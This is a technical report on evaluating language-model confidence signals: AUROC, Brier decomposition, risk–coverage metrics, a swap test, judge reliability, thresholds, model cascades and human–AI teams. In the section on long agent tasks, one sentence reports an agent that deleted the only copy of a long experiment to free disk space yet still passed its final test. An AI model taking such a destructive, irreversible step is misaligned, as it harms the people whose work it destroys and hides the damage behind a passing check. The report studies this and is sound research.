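AUROC does not depend on how many errors a model makes. A model that is wrong half the time and one that is wrong 5% of the time can both have an AUROC of 0.80. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) counts this as an advantage, since it lets AUROC "normalize" differences in accuracy between models.

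But a change in accuracy can still raise or lower AUROC. The selection effect lowers it. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes an opposing effect that psychologists have long known about. Someone who can barely tell two options apart has little information with which to judge their own answers. In the standard model of such tasks, an ideal judge, who uses all the information they have, has an AUROC of about 0.66 when they are right 69% of the time and about 0.90 when they are right 93% of the time.

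Servajean and Servajean estimate how well a model would have to tell the options apart to produce its confidence ratings, and divide this by how well it actually tells them apart. A ratio of 1 means the ratings use all the available information. For GPT-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Medium on three two-option tasks, the ratio ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. AUROC mostly followed the difficulty of the task (a rank correlation of 0.9). In one comparison across tasks, Mistral had a higher ratio than DeepSeek but a lower AUROC.

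This correction was designed for questions with two options. For factual questions, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) instead uses mutual information, which measures how much a confidence score reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right. The least accurate model in that study had the most informative confidence scores.

*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* rejects comparisons of AUROC between models with different errors, but allows them when the task is to detect images from outside the models' training data. In that task, the same images count as foreign for every model, so all the models are tested on the same problem. This suggests that comparisons of error detection should also use a fixed set of answers, with two confidence scores compared on that set.

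### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score can at least be taken apart. Sort the answers into groups that share a confidence value. Group k contains a share w_k of the answers, has confidence c_k and is right a share a_k of the time. Its mean squared error is

a_k(1 − c_k)² + (1 − a_k)c_k² = (c_k − a_k)² + a_k(1 − a_k)

Averaged over the groups, the last term equals a(1 − a) − Σ_k w_k(a_k − a)², where a is overall accuracy. This gives

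Brier = Σ_k w_k(c_k − a_k)² − Σ_k w_k(a_k − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first sum is the calibration term, which is zero when confidence matches accuracy in every group. The second is resolution, which grows as the groups differ more in accuracy. The last term, the outcome variance, depends only on overall accuracy. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits this split to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who published it in 1973. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended it to other scores that are best on average when confidence equals the true probability.

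*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) proves that resolution is also the variance that confidence would have after perfect recalibration. Recalibration therefore changes resolution only if it merges groups.

The 100 answers from the opening section are split into high confidence, set at 0.91, and low confidence, set at 0.29. Intervention A made the model confident in more of its errors, and Intervention B corrected the errors that were easy to detect.

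| | Before | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration term | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.026 |
| Resolution | 0.085 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| Outcome variance | 0.210 | 0.192 | 0.090 |
| Brier score (from unrounded terms) | 0.125 | 0.182 | 0.110 |

B has the best Brier score, but only because its higher accuracy reduced the outcome variance. Its resolution is the worst of the three, partly because resolution can't exceed the outcome variance. But even as a share of that variance, B's resolution falls from 40% to 6%, compared with 12% for A. Splitting the Brier score separates calibration from discrimination, but it doesn't separate a damaged signal from the selection effect.

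B also fails a common test of usefulness, which requires resolution to be larger than the calibration term. A constant confidence of 0.90 would score 0.090, better than B's 0.110. B fails because its low-confidence answers are now right 71% of the time but still have a confidence of 0.29. Recalibration would fix this.

### Risk–coverage curves and their areas

A risk–coverage curve shows what a user of selective answering would experience. To draw one, rank the answers from most to least confident and keep the top i of them, for every i from 1 to n. Coverage is i/n, and the risk is the error rate among the answers kept. The area under the curve is the average of these error rates:

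AURC = (1/n) · Σ_i (errors among the top i) / i

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets this as the error rate to expect if someone picked the coverage at random.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) gives far too much weight to a few confident errors. AURC averages the error rates when only the most confident answer is kept, then the top two, and so on. With 100 answers, an error in first place raises all 100 error rates, especially those where few answers are kept, and counts about seven times as much as an error in 50th place. A system can then get a better AURC despite having both lower accuracy and a worse confidence ranking. The paper reports a real case among image classifiers, where a handful of confident errors decided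 the comparison. Many of the images behind those errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

Their alternative divides by all n answers instead of the i kept:

AUGRC = (1/n) · Σ_i (errors among the top i) / n

This is the rate of undetected errors, averaged over all levels of coverage. An error in first place now counts only about twice as much as one in 50th. The area also follows directly from accuracy and AUROC:

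AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

For the 100 answers, AUGRC is 0.081 before the intervention, 0.106 after A and 0.037 after B. Lower is better, so A made things worse for the user and B made them much better, even though AUROC was nearly the same for both (0.63 and 0.64). When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores by AUGRC instead of AURC, the top three changed on five of six datasets.

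AUGRC is a good summary of whether users are better off across many possible thresholds, but it doesn't measure whether the confidence got worse. If an intervention raised accuracy from 70% to 90% and made confidence completely random, AUGRC would still improve, from 0.081 to 0.050. Someone who will keep only the most confident fifth of the answers should look at the error rate among those answers, since AUGRC averages over all levels of coverage, most of which they will never use.

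### A swap test for a damaged signal

To find out whether the confidence itself got worse, an engineer can score the new answers twice, once with the new confidence and once with the old. Both scores then use the same right and wrong answers, so the selection effect cannot bias the comparison.

Here, "old confidence" means the unmodified model's confidence in the new answer. To measure token probability, the engineer runs the finished answer through the unmodified model. For agreement, they count how many of the unmodified model's samples match the new answer. For stated confidence, they ask the unmodified model to rate the new answer.

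The total change in AUROC then splits into two parts:

change from the answers = AUROC(new answers, old confidence) − AUROC(old answers, old confidence)

change from the signal = AUROC(new answers, new confidence) − AUROC(new answers, old confidence)

For the 100 answers, suppose that A replaced four low-confidence errors with high-confidence correct answers and left the other 96 unchanged. Suppose also that the original model has low confidence in every corrected answer that A or B produces.

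| AUROC | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Old answers, old confidence | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| New answers, old confidence | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| New answers, new confidence | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Only questions with the same outcome both times, old confidence | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Only questions with the same outcome both times, new confidence | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Under A, the change in answers accounts for a drop of 0.04 and the change in confidence for a drop of 0.16. Under B, the change in answers accounts for a drop of 0.30, and the confidence improves by 0.11.

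The 0.11 improvement overstates B's benefit. The original model assigned higher probability to other answers on those 20 questions, so it was bound to assign the corrected answers low confidence, which makes its confidence look less informative than it was. The last two rows avoid this problem by excluding every question whose outcome changed. On the remaining questions, B doesn't change AUROC, while A still lowers it by 0.19.

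Evaluations should report separately on the questions a model answered wrong both before and after the intervention. Under A, the model was confident in 6 of these 26 answers before and 18 after. Under B, it was confident in 6 of 10 both times. A rise on these questions does not prove that confidence has become less informative, because it may have risen evenly across all questions, and a higher threshold would then correct for it. Under A, however, the share of confident answers rose by 46 percentage points on questions wrong both times and by 9 on questions right both times.

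A model can give different wrong answers before and after the intervention, so the engineer should also check the cases where the answer's wording or meaning stayed the same. When answers or confidence scores come from random sampling, some will change between runs even without an intervention. Running the unmodified model twice and applying the same test to the two runs shows how large a difference chance can produce.

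The closest published method is Yang and colleagues' proposal for comparing calibration. One version keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. This retained at least 55% of the questions in every comparison, with a median of 78%. Another version has both models judge the same pool of answers, much as in the swap test. At least one of these controls changed which model had the lower ECE in 72% of 120 comparisons, which were between small and large models or between models with and without reasoning.

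Yang and colleagues recommend a third version as the default, which reweights one model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. To bring a model from 90% down to 70%, each right answer counts as 0.78 of an answer and each wrong one as 3. This removes the advantage that ECE and the Brier score give to accurate models. It cannot remove the selection effect, because the upweighted errors are still the hard ones that the intervention did not fix. Reweighting also does not change AUROC, which compares right answers with wrong ones whatever their proportions. The matched questions are therefore the better control for a before-and-after test.

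An experiment with image classifiers shows how to hold answers fixed in practice. Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, paired a large model with a much smaller one and took a weighted sum of their logits, with weights fitted on held-out data. The pair was more accurate than the large model alone and had a higher AUROC, so its better AUROC might have come from its different answers. They therefore tested a version that kept the large model's answers and used the pair only for confidence:

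confidence = probability that the pair gives to the large model's answer

AUROC improved by a similar amount, as did coverage at a required accuracy of 98%, which almost always matched the full pair's. Since the answers were identical to the large model's, the gain had to come from better confidence. Zhou and colleagues did not test language models, but the same design works for any intervention that lets an engineer score an answer without adopting it.

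### Marking errors that favour one score

All these measures depend on the answers being marked correctly. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that random marking errors pull AUROC toward 0.5 but favour no confidence score over another. Marking errors that are related to the confidence score do favour some scores, and collecting more data does not correct this.

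Answer length is the main example of a factor that can distort both confidence and correctness scores, and it also affected the overlap scores in the DoLa experiments. A long correct answer can get both a low sequence probability and a low overlap score, so the low confidence appears to have detected an error. In Santilli and colleagues' experiments, answer length alone was competitive as a confidence score when answers were marked by word overlap, but it ranked last when another language model marked them.

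The researchers also had four people mark each of 450 answers. The agreement figures below are Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.83 to 0.86 between people, and 0.80 to 0.85 between people and a language model prompted to judge the answers. It was 0 between people and ROUGE-L, a common overlap score, at the popular cutoff of 0.5.

The danger is greater when comparing a model before and after an intervention, because many interventions, including preference training and step-by-step prompting, change the length of answers. The marking errors then change along with the model, and the swap test does not protect against this because it relies on the same marks.

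Language models are better judges of answers than word overlap, but they do not always agree. Sun had judges mark the same two sets of answers, one from Llama 3 8B Instruct and one from the same model with an adapter, a small trained network that adjusts its logits. One judge scored the adapter's answers 1 point higher than the original model's. The same judge with different instructions scored them 3 points lower, and a different judge scored them 21 points lower. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found that averaging several judges gives more reliable results. They also suggest including tasks whose answers a program can check. Santilli and colleagues add that a judge's marks and a model's stated confidence might both be affected by writing style, which would create a less noticeable form of the same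 kind of bias.

### Thresholds that do not transfer

AUROC and other area-under-the-curve measures don't depend on a particular threshold, but a working system needs one. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether thresholds chosen on one set of questions work on another. They set each threshold to flag a target share of the wrong answers on 500 questions, then measured the share of wrong answers it flagged on 1,000 others. The table gives the average gap between the target and measured shares for Llama 3 8B, over all targets from 0 to 100%. The test questions always came from TriviaQA.

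| Confidence score | Threshold from TriviaQA | From Google search questions | From school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |
| Probe | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |

A gap of 0.255 means a system meant to catch 80% of errors might catch only about 55%. Semantic entropy was among the few scores that held up well on every dataset. The pattern was weaker with GPT-4o-mini, where several scores did no worse with a threshold chosen on other data.

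An intervention, even a prompt, can cause the same problem without any change in the questions, because it changes the scores the threshold is applied to. When Bakman and colleagues told the models to be confident and avoid hesitation, the confidence scores became worse at ranking answers, especially the scores based on GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. Adding typing errors to the questions or putting earlier conversation before them had little effect on most scores.

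### Good AUROC, poor results at strict limits

Sometimes no confidence threshold can meet a given error limit, even when AUROC is high. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 700 of them correctly. It gives the same answer every time to 500 of the questions, so those answers all have a semantic entropy of zero, and 60 of them are wrong. Suppose also that semantic entropy ranks the other 500 answers perfectly. AUROC is then 0.86. But the 500 most confident answers have an error rate of 12%, and a threshold can't separate them because their entropy is the same. Accepting the 260 correct answers among the rest lowers the error rate only to 7.9%, so no threshold can meet a limit of 5%.

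Phillips and colleagues found this kind of floor in the study of small models described in the opening section. They measured its consequences with what they call target calibration error:

TCE = average over targets α of |error rate on test questions − α|

where the system sets its threshold on other questions to meet each target α, from 5% to 30%. Unlike ECE, this measure does not require the scores to be probabilities. It asks whether a system tuned to a 10% error rate delivers one.

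To lower the floor, they fit a logistic regression with two inputs, entropy and the probe's output. The two signals were only moderately correlated on TriviaQA (0.34 to 0.54, depending on the model), so each provided information the other lacked. Combining them improved both AUROC and target calibration error in most cases. Adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help on a set of hard medical questions, where the models were often wrong and the probe was harder to calibrate.

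The results may be slightly optimistic because Phillips and colleagues fitted the probe and the combination on the same data. When the target is strict, a system may decline every question. In calculating target calibration error, they then give it the error rate of the model without selection, which can penalise it less than other reasonable choices would. Coverage is therefore worth reporting alongside this metric.

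### Gains that disappear under stricter tests

Sun's study of truthfulness methods shows that much of an apparent gain can come from how a method is tested. The adapter mentioned above seemed to raise Llama's score on TruthfulQA by 7.5 points, but 27% of the test questions overlapped with the adapter's training data. When trained on a different dataset, it gained 1 point on a sample of 100 questions but scored 2.0 points below the unmodified model on all 817.

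That last figure does not show that the adapter does harm. The adapter did better on 72 questions and worse on 88, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4.9 to +1.1. The 7.5-point figure is also doubtful, because another table in the paper reports a loss of 1.5 points at the same 27% overlap.

Besides separate training data and several judges, Sun used four other controls:

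- Simple baselines. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.3 gained 2 points on the 100 questions, more than the adapter did.
- Matched subsets. Among answers of similar length, the adapter's 1-point gain fell to 0.5. Among questions where the model did not refuse, it became a loss of 2.2.
- Repeated runs with different random seeds, which gave the noise estimate of 1.3 points mentioned earlier.
- Confidence intervals from resampling. Even with 817 questions, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 4.8 points or more.

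Small samples can also overstate the gain from methods that work. Having the model criticise and revise its own answer gained 12 points on 100 questions but only 3.1 on the full set.

Sun applied these controls to accuracy. They matter even more for measures of confidence, whose precision depends largely on the number of wrong answers. With 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of roughly 0.1, which is larger than most of the changes reported in studies of these interventions.

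### A reporting protocol

A study that claims an intervention improved accuracy without harming confidence, or that it harmed confidence, could support the claim as follows.

1. Run the model with and without the intervention on the same questions, using at least three random seeds. Report how many questions were right both times, corrected, newly wrong, and wrong both times. Use several judges and check a sample of their marks by hand.
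2. Measure confidence from several sources, such as token probability, agreement among samples and stated confidence, and add a probe if the activations are available. Apply the swap test to each, and report the questions that were wrong both times separately.
3. Give the error rate and the number of undetected errors at coverages chosen in advance, for example 50%, 80% and 95%. Fixed coverage makes the comparison fair even if the intervention raised every confidence score. Then repeat the measurement at the old threshold, to show what happens to a user who does not adjust it.
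4. Choose new thresholds on one set of questions and test them on another, including a set of a different kind.
5. Give a 95% confidence interval for every difference. To compute one, draw questions at random with replacement, keep each question's old and new results together, recalculate the difference, and repeat at least 1,000 times. If the kept answers contain no errors at all, resampling cannot show the uncertainty. In that case, 300 kept answers without an error show only that the true error rate is probably below 1%.

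## When a reliable error signal is worth more than extra accuracy

Suppose these measurements show that an intervention makes a model right more often but its mistakes harder to spot. Whether to use it depends mainly on how much harm an undetected mistake would do compared with the effort of checking for it, and on whether the check would catch it.

### When a model should answer

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the basic rule for when a pattern recognition system should decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates the rule as declining whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from declining.

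Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses c, and declining to answer earns 0. Answering then has a positive expected payoff when the probability of being right is above c/(1 + c). Kalai and colleagues propose the same payoffs for tests, but they choose this threshold first and derive the penalty c from it.

In the example of 100 answers, intervention A raised accuracy from 70% to 74% but made the model confident in 12 more errors. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, an error loses c points, and declining scores 0. Before A, 60 of the 66 high-confidence answers were right, so giving them is better than declining if c is below 10. After A, 70 of 88 are right, so c must be below about 3.9. At c = 5, the original model scores 60 − 6 · 5 = 30 by giving only its high-confidence answers. With A, the same policy scores −20, so the best option is to decline every question and score 0. A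 gives a higher score only when c is below about 0.83, where an error does less harm than a right answer does good.

The rule requires the true probability of being right. If a model is overconfident by a consistent amount, an engineer can correct for it by using marked answers to choose the threshold. Errors that vary by type of question are harder to correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. With a language model, that might mean one threshold for law and another for medicine.

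### Undetected errors against checks

Now suppose that a person checks every low-confidence answer and corrects it if necessary. Intervention A reduces checks from 34 to 12 but raises undetected errors from 6 to 18, so it saves 22 checks and adds 12 errors. A is therefore worse overall if preventing an undetected error is worth more than 22/12, or about 1.8, checks. If a check takes five minutes, that threshold is about nine minutes of work. Preventing most errors in medicine or law is worth far more than that.

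This assumes that checkers correct every error they see. They receive 24 wrong answers before A and 8 after it, so poor checkers miss more errors with the original model. If they correct only half of the errors they see, 18 errors reach the user before A and 22 after it. A then adds only 4 errors, and the break-even point rises to 5.5 checks per error. If they correct only a quarter, 24 errors reach the user either way, and A saves 22 checks without adding errors. If nobody checks and the user needs an answer to every question, A is better, with 26 errors instead of 30.

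Intervention B, which corrected 20 low-confidence errors, involves no such tradeoff. It needs 14 checks instead of 34 and adds no undetected errors.

### Large and small gains in accuracy

Published studies rarely report undetected errors, but accuracy and AUROC allow a rough estimate. The estimates below are this report's own calculation. They assume that confidence scores follow a normal distribution for right answers and another, with the same spread, for wrong ones. They also assume that the user sets the threshold so that it flags 10% of the right answers for checking. The share of wrong answers that the threshold misses is then

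missed share = Φ(1.28 − d), where d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations.

On ARC-Challenge, Cheng and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 90.50% to 97.67% and lowered its AUROC from 0.860 to 0.774. By the formula, the share of errors missed rises from 40% to 59%. But errors per 100 questions fall from 9.5 to 2.3, so undetected errors fall from about 3.8 to 1.4. Checks also fall, from about 15 to 11. No drop in AUROC could have cancelled this gain, because even a user who caught none of the 2.3 remaining errors would miss fewer than the 3.8 missed before.

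Those accuracies look too high, as noted earlier, but the conclusion does not depend on them. The same calculation gives fewer undetected errors with step-by-step reasoning than with direct answers in all six comparisons. For the distilled model on MMLU, for instance, they fall from about 31 to 18 per 100 questions. Step-by-step reasoning is therefore the better choice in these cases for a user who cares about undetected errors, whether AUROC fell because of the selection effect or because the signal itself got worse.

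It takes a much smaller drop in AUROC to cancel a small gain in accuracy than a large one. The table starts from a model with 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.80, which has about 10.7 undetected errors per 100 questions. For each gain in accuracy, it shows how far AUROC would have to fall to keep the number of undetected errors the same.

| Accuracy after the intervention (%) | AUROC that cancels the gain |
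|---|---|
| 81 | 0.79 |
| 82 | 0.77 |
| 85 | 0.69 |
| 88 | 0.51 |
| 90 | None |

A two-point accuracy gain offsets a drop of about 0.03 in AUROC, which many of the studies in this report could not reliably detect. Yu and colleagues measured a gain of only 0.29 points from DoLa on TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B. If AUROC starts at 0.80, a drop of less than 0.003 would cancel that gain.

Stricter checking makes the error signal matter more. If the threshold flags 30% of the right answers instead of 10%, a fall from 0.80 to 0.78 is enough to cancel the two-point gain. Both cases assume the user resets the threshold after the intervention.

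Assuming a normal distribution also underestimates how many errors are very confident. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that models consistently answered correctly and put them in a slightly different setting, such as a child asking for help with a school project. Some answers became wrong, and 10% to 40% of these errors had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Normally distributed scores could produce that much overlap, but about 20% of Mistral 7B Instruct's errors in one test had a token probability of 0.9 or more, so raising the threshold would not remove them quickly. Phillips and colleagues found the same kind of problem in answers with almost no semantic entropy. The estimates are therefore more reliable for a moderate threshold than for the strict one needed by a hospital that wants almost no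 errors.

### People who act on a model's confidence

The calculations so far treat the checker as someone who follows a threshold exactly. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, started from the same idealised person but allowed for the person's own mistakes. The user either accepts the model's recommendation or solves the task personally, which costs λ in time and effort. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses β. If the user is right with probability a when working alone, accepting is better when the model's confidence is at least

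a − λ/(1 + β)

With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.75 for a perfect user and 0.55 for a user who is right 80% of the time. As the penalty for errors grows, the effort saved matters less and the threshold approaches the user's own accuracy.

The user ignores recommendations when the model's confidence is below the threshold, so the model's accuracy affects the result only above it. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to maximise the expected payoff of the whole team. These classifiers were less accurate on doubtful cases, but they made confident predictions more often and more accurately. On an artificial dataset designed to show the effect, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.3%, while the team's realised payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654.

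The results on real data are much less encouraging. Bansal and colleagues tried two types of classifier on four real datasets, covering credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The payoff expected from the classifiers' own probabilities usually rose, but the payoff from the decisions fell in all eight cases. The expected payoff is higher when a right answer has a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.90, although the user accepts both and the decision is the same. On one credit dataset, the new classifier became uncertain about every case, so the human had to make all the decisions. The payoff was 0.5, compared with 0.575 for the team using the more accurate classifier.

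An exhaustive search over simplified versions of the datasets found linear classifiers that slightly improved the realised payoff on two of the four real datasets. So the most accurate model need not be the best teammate, but the paper used simulated users and does not show that giving up accuracy usually helps.

A study with people gives better evidence that accuracy alone is not enough. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), people worked with a classifier for 150 rounds. Halfway through, the researchers replaced it with one that was 85% accurate instead of 80%. When the new classifier made errors where people had not learned to expect them, they did worse than they would have with the old one, because they had to relearn when to trust it. An update that kept the old pattern of errors improved their results. Experienced users' knowledge of a model's weaknesses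 is itself an error signal, and an intervention can disrupt it even if the model's confidence scores are as good as before.

People can also learn to correct for a model's poor calibration. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI was right, based only on its stated confidence. Over 50 rounds, their accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with an overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one. With a well-calibrated AI, it reached 86%. When higher confidence meant a lower chance of being right, accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of participants never learned the pattern.

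This suggests that discrimination matters more than calibration for regular users, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Participants learned immediately after every round whether the AI had been right, and the researchers set its confidence to distinguish right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99. A doctor using a real model may not learn of an error for months, and the model's confidence levels for right and wrong answers will overlap far more.

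A better error signal helps little if people don't use it, and other research casts doubt on how much calibration alone helps them. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes one user study in which people did better with deliberately skewed confidence scores and another in which scores helped equally whether or not they were calibrated. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier work in which confidence scores barely affected trust, while a model's stated and observed accuracy affected it more.

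Some people make poor use of even a model's answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing recommendations from an AI they knew to be about 76% accurate. Adding explanations did not help (48.8%). If the AI was still about 76% accurate on these questions, participants would have done much better by accepting every answer. When the people checking a model's answers use them this poorly, the more accurate model is the better choice.

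The teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering quiz questions with AI help, did much better. Wrong AI advice misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where they had been right, and they missed 3.9% of the chances to correct their own mistakes. But when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the share of missed chances rose to 64.5%. Skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using the AI, so an expert in the subject is not necessarily good at checking the AI's answers.

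A system could instead decide which questions to send to a person. According to Nalisnick and colleagues, if all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to send a question to the person when they are more likely than the model to be right. The system therefore has to estimate both the person's accuracy and the model's for each question. This gets harder as the person's expertise grows, and Nalisnick and colleagues argue that the system cannot do it reliably when the person relies on information it doesn't have, such as what a doctor has learned about a patient over many years.

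### Passing uncertain questions to a stronger model

The checker can also be another model. In a cascade, a small model answers every question, and the system passes those with low confidence to a larger one. If c_s and c_l are the costs of running the two models and ρ is the share of questions passed on, *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) gives the average cost per question as

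c_s + ρ · c_l

The system costs less when the small model hands off fewer questions it could have answered. Burleigh (2026) tested this in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* at Khan Academy, an online education provider. The models made 2,100 decisions about whether students had shown they understood a piece of mathematics. The table gives the models' agreement with human markers as Cohen's kappa. The formula gives the costs of the cascades.

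| | GPT-5.4 nano, then GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model's accuracy (%) | 88.2 | 91.7 | 89.5 |
| AUROC of its stated confidence | 0.757 | 0.857 | 0.678 |
| Share passed on (%) | 47 | 7 | 13 |
| Kappa, small model alone | 0.677 | 0.783 | 0.740 |
| Kappa, cascade | 0.763 | 0.802 | 0.783 |
| Kappa, large model alone | 0.770 | 0.819 | 0.810 |
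| Cost per 1,000 decisions, cascade | $3.54 | $2.27 | $1.09 |
| Cost per 1,000 decisions, large model alone | $6.88 | $9.49 | $5.59 |

Burleigh concludes that whether a cascade works depends on the quality of the small model's confidence as well as its accuracy. GPT-5.4 nano was less accurate than Gemini Flash-Lite, but its cascade came closer to the large model's result. Gemini gave only three confidence values, nearly all close to 1, so no threshold could bring its cascade up to the large model's result.

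That comparison measures each cascade against its own large model. Compared directly, Gemini's cascade had a higher kappa than GPT's at less than a third of the cost, even though a poor error signal limited what Gemini's large model could add. GPT's cascade had a better error signal but weaker models.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derived how much the signal contributes. Let a_s and a_l be the accuracies of the small and large models. Averaged over every possible share of questions passed on, the advantage over passing on the same number at random is

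a_s(1 − a_s) · (AUROC_s − ½) − a_l(1 − a_l) · (AUROC_l − ½)

Both AUROCs use the small model's confidence. The first measures how well that confidence separates the small model's right answers from its wrong ones, and the second measures how well it does the same for the large model's answers. If the small model is unsure only about questions that the large model also gets wrong, passing them to the large model helps little.

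The formula also gives a break-even point for a cascade. Raising the small model's accuracy from 80% to 82% raises the system's average accuracy by only one point before counting the signal's contribution, because the large model answers half of the questions on average. If AUROC_l stays the same, a fall in AUROC_s from 0.80 to about 0.76 cancels that gain. This break-even point is close to the 0.77 for human checkers, although the two calculations rest on different assumptions.

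An error signal can raise accuracy by more than many interventions do. Bouchard tested cascades drawn from eight models on five benchmarks, with nine ways of deciding when to pass a question to the next model. Two-model cascades were on average 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model available for the same budget. Allowing more than two models did not improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons. When Bouchard simulated confidence scores with an AUROC of 0.9, a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks, but only if the scores reflected the current model's own errors rather than difficulty shared by all the models.

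If the signal is worth so much, an engineer might deliberately give up accuracy to improve it. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, did this with a fine-tuning method named Gatekeeper. On answers the small model gets right, the loss rewards high confidence as usual. On those it gets wrong, the loss pushes the probabilities toward equality across all the options:

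loss = α · (cross-entropy on right answers) + (1 − α) · (KL divergence from equal probabilities on wrong answers)

A low α gives more weight to the second part. With image classifiers and with the language model Gemma 2B, lower values of α improved the choice of questions to pass to a larger model but reduced the small model's own accuracy. The small model stopped answering some hard questions correctly, which matters little when the larger model will answer them anyway. Telling Gemma to be less confident did not reliably help.

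Rabanser and colleagues report that, on ARC-Challenge, their system achieved ten times as large a share of the possible benefit after tuning. That share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have been at most about 10% before tuning, which means the untuned signal was hardly better than passing on questions at random. An engineer whose signal is already good should expect a much smaller improvement.

Very small models may have no usable signal in their token probabilities. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) tested four model families on five datasets, and in three of them average entropy was below 0.001 bits. Right and wrong answers had the same near-zero entropy, so no entropy threshold could be used to choose which questions to pass on.

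Calibration can matter more in a cascade than for a single model. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports that calibrating confidence improved the choice between Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on all five datasets tested. The system compares the two models' confidence, so if one is more overconfident, the comparison is biased towards it. Recalibrating each model separately can change which one is selected.

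### Tasks in which one error spoils later steps

An undetected error does more harm when later work builds on it. If each step of a 20-step task has a 1% chance of an undetected error, about 18% of runs will contain at least one. At 2% per step, about 33% will.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs by AI agents on long tasks such as repairing software or analysing biological data. After its first mistake, an agent completed the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never detected the mistake. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong, though some of that increase may reflect harder tasks. A warning at the first mistake could save a lot of later work.

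The damage from an agent's mistakes depends on how much feedback its environment provides. Agents repairing software often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered anyway, because error messages and other feedback exposed the problem. Agents operating computers noticed more of their mistakes but had less feedback to help them recover. An agent can also do harm and still pass its final test, as one did after deleting the only copy of a long experiment to free disk space.

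Long tasks therefore make a good error signal more valuable, but current signals are weak until near the end of the task. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters to state their confidence at every step of difficult research tasks. At the last step, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal they tested exceeded 0.60, and after 90% of the run all were still below 0.70.

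The agents often changed direction, which helps to explain the weak early signals. On one set of web-research questions, 87% of runs included at least one change, and the average was 8.5 per run. Confidence in an abandoned line of search is a poor predictor of whether the final answer is correct. Li and colleagues found that restarting a run when its final confidence was low worked better than interrupting it midway. For this kind of task, an engineer should be most reluctant to accept an intervention that makes confidence at the last step less informative.

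### Choosing between accuracy and the signal

Accuracy should take priority over a reliable error signal when nobody can act on a warning. If a translation app must always produce a sentence and no one checks its output, identifying the doubtful sentences has no benefit. Accuracy should also take priority when the gain is large enough, as with step-by-step reasoning, because the total number of errors can fall below the number that previously went undetected.

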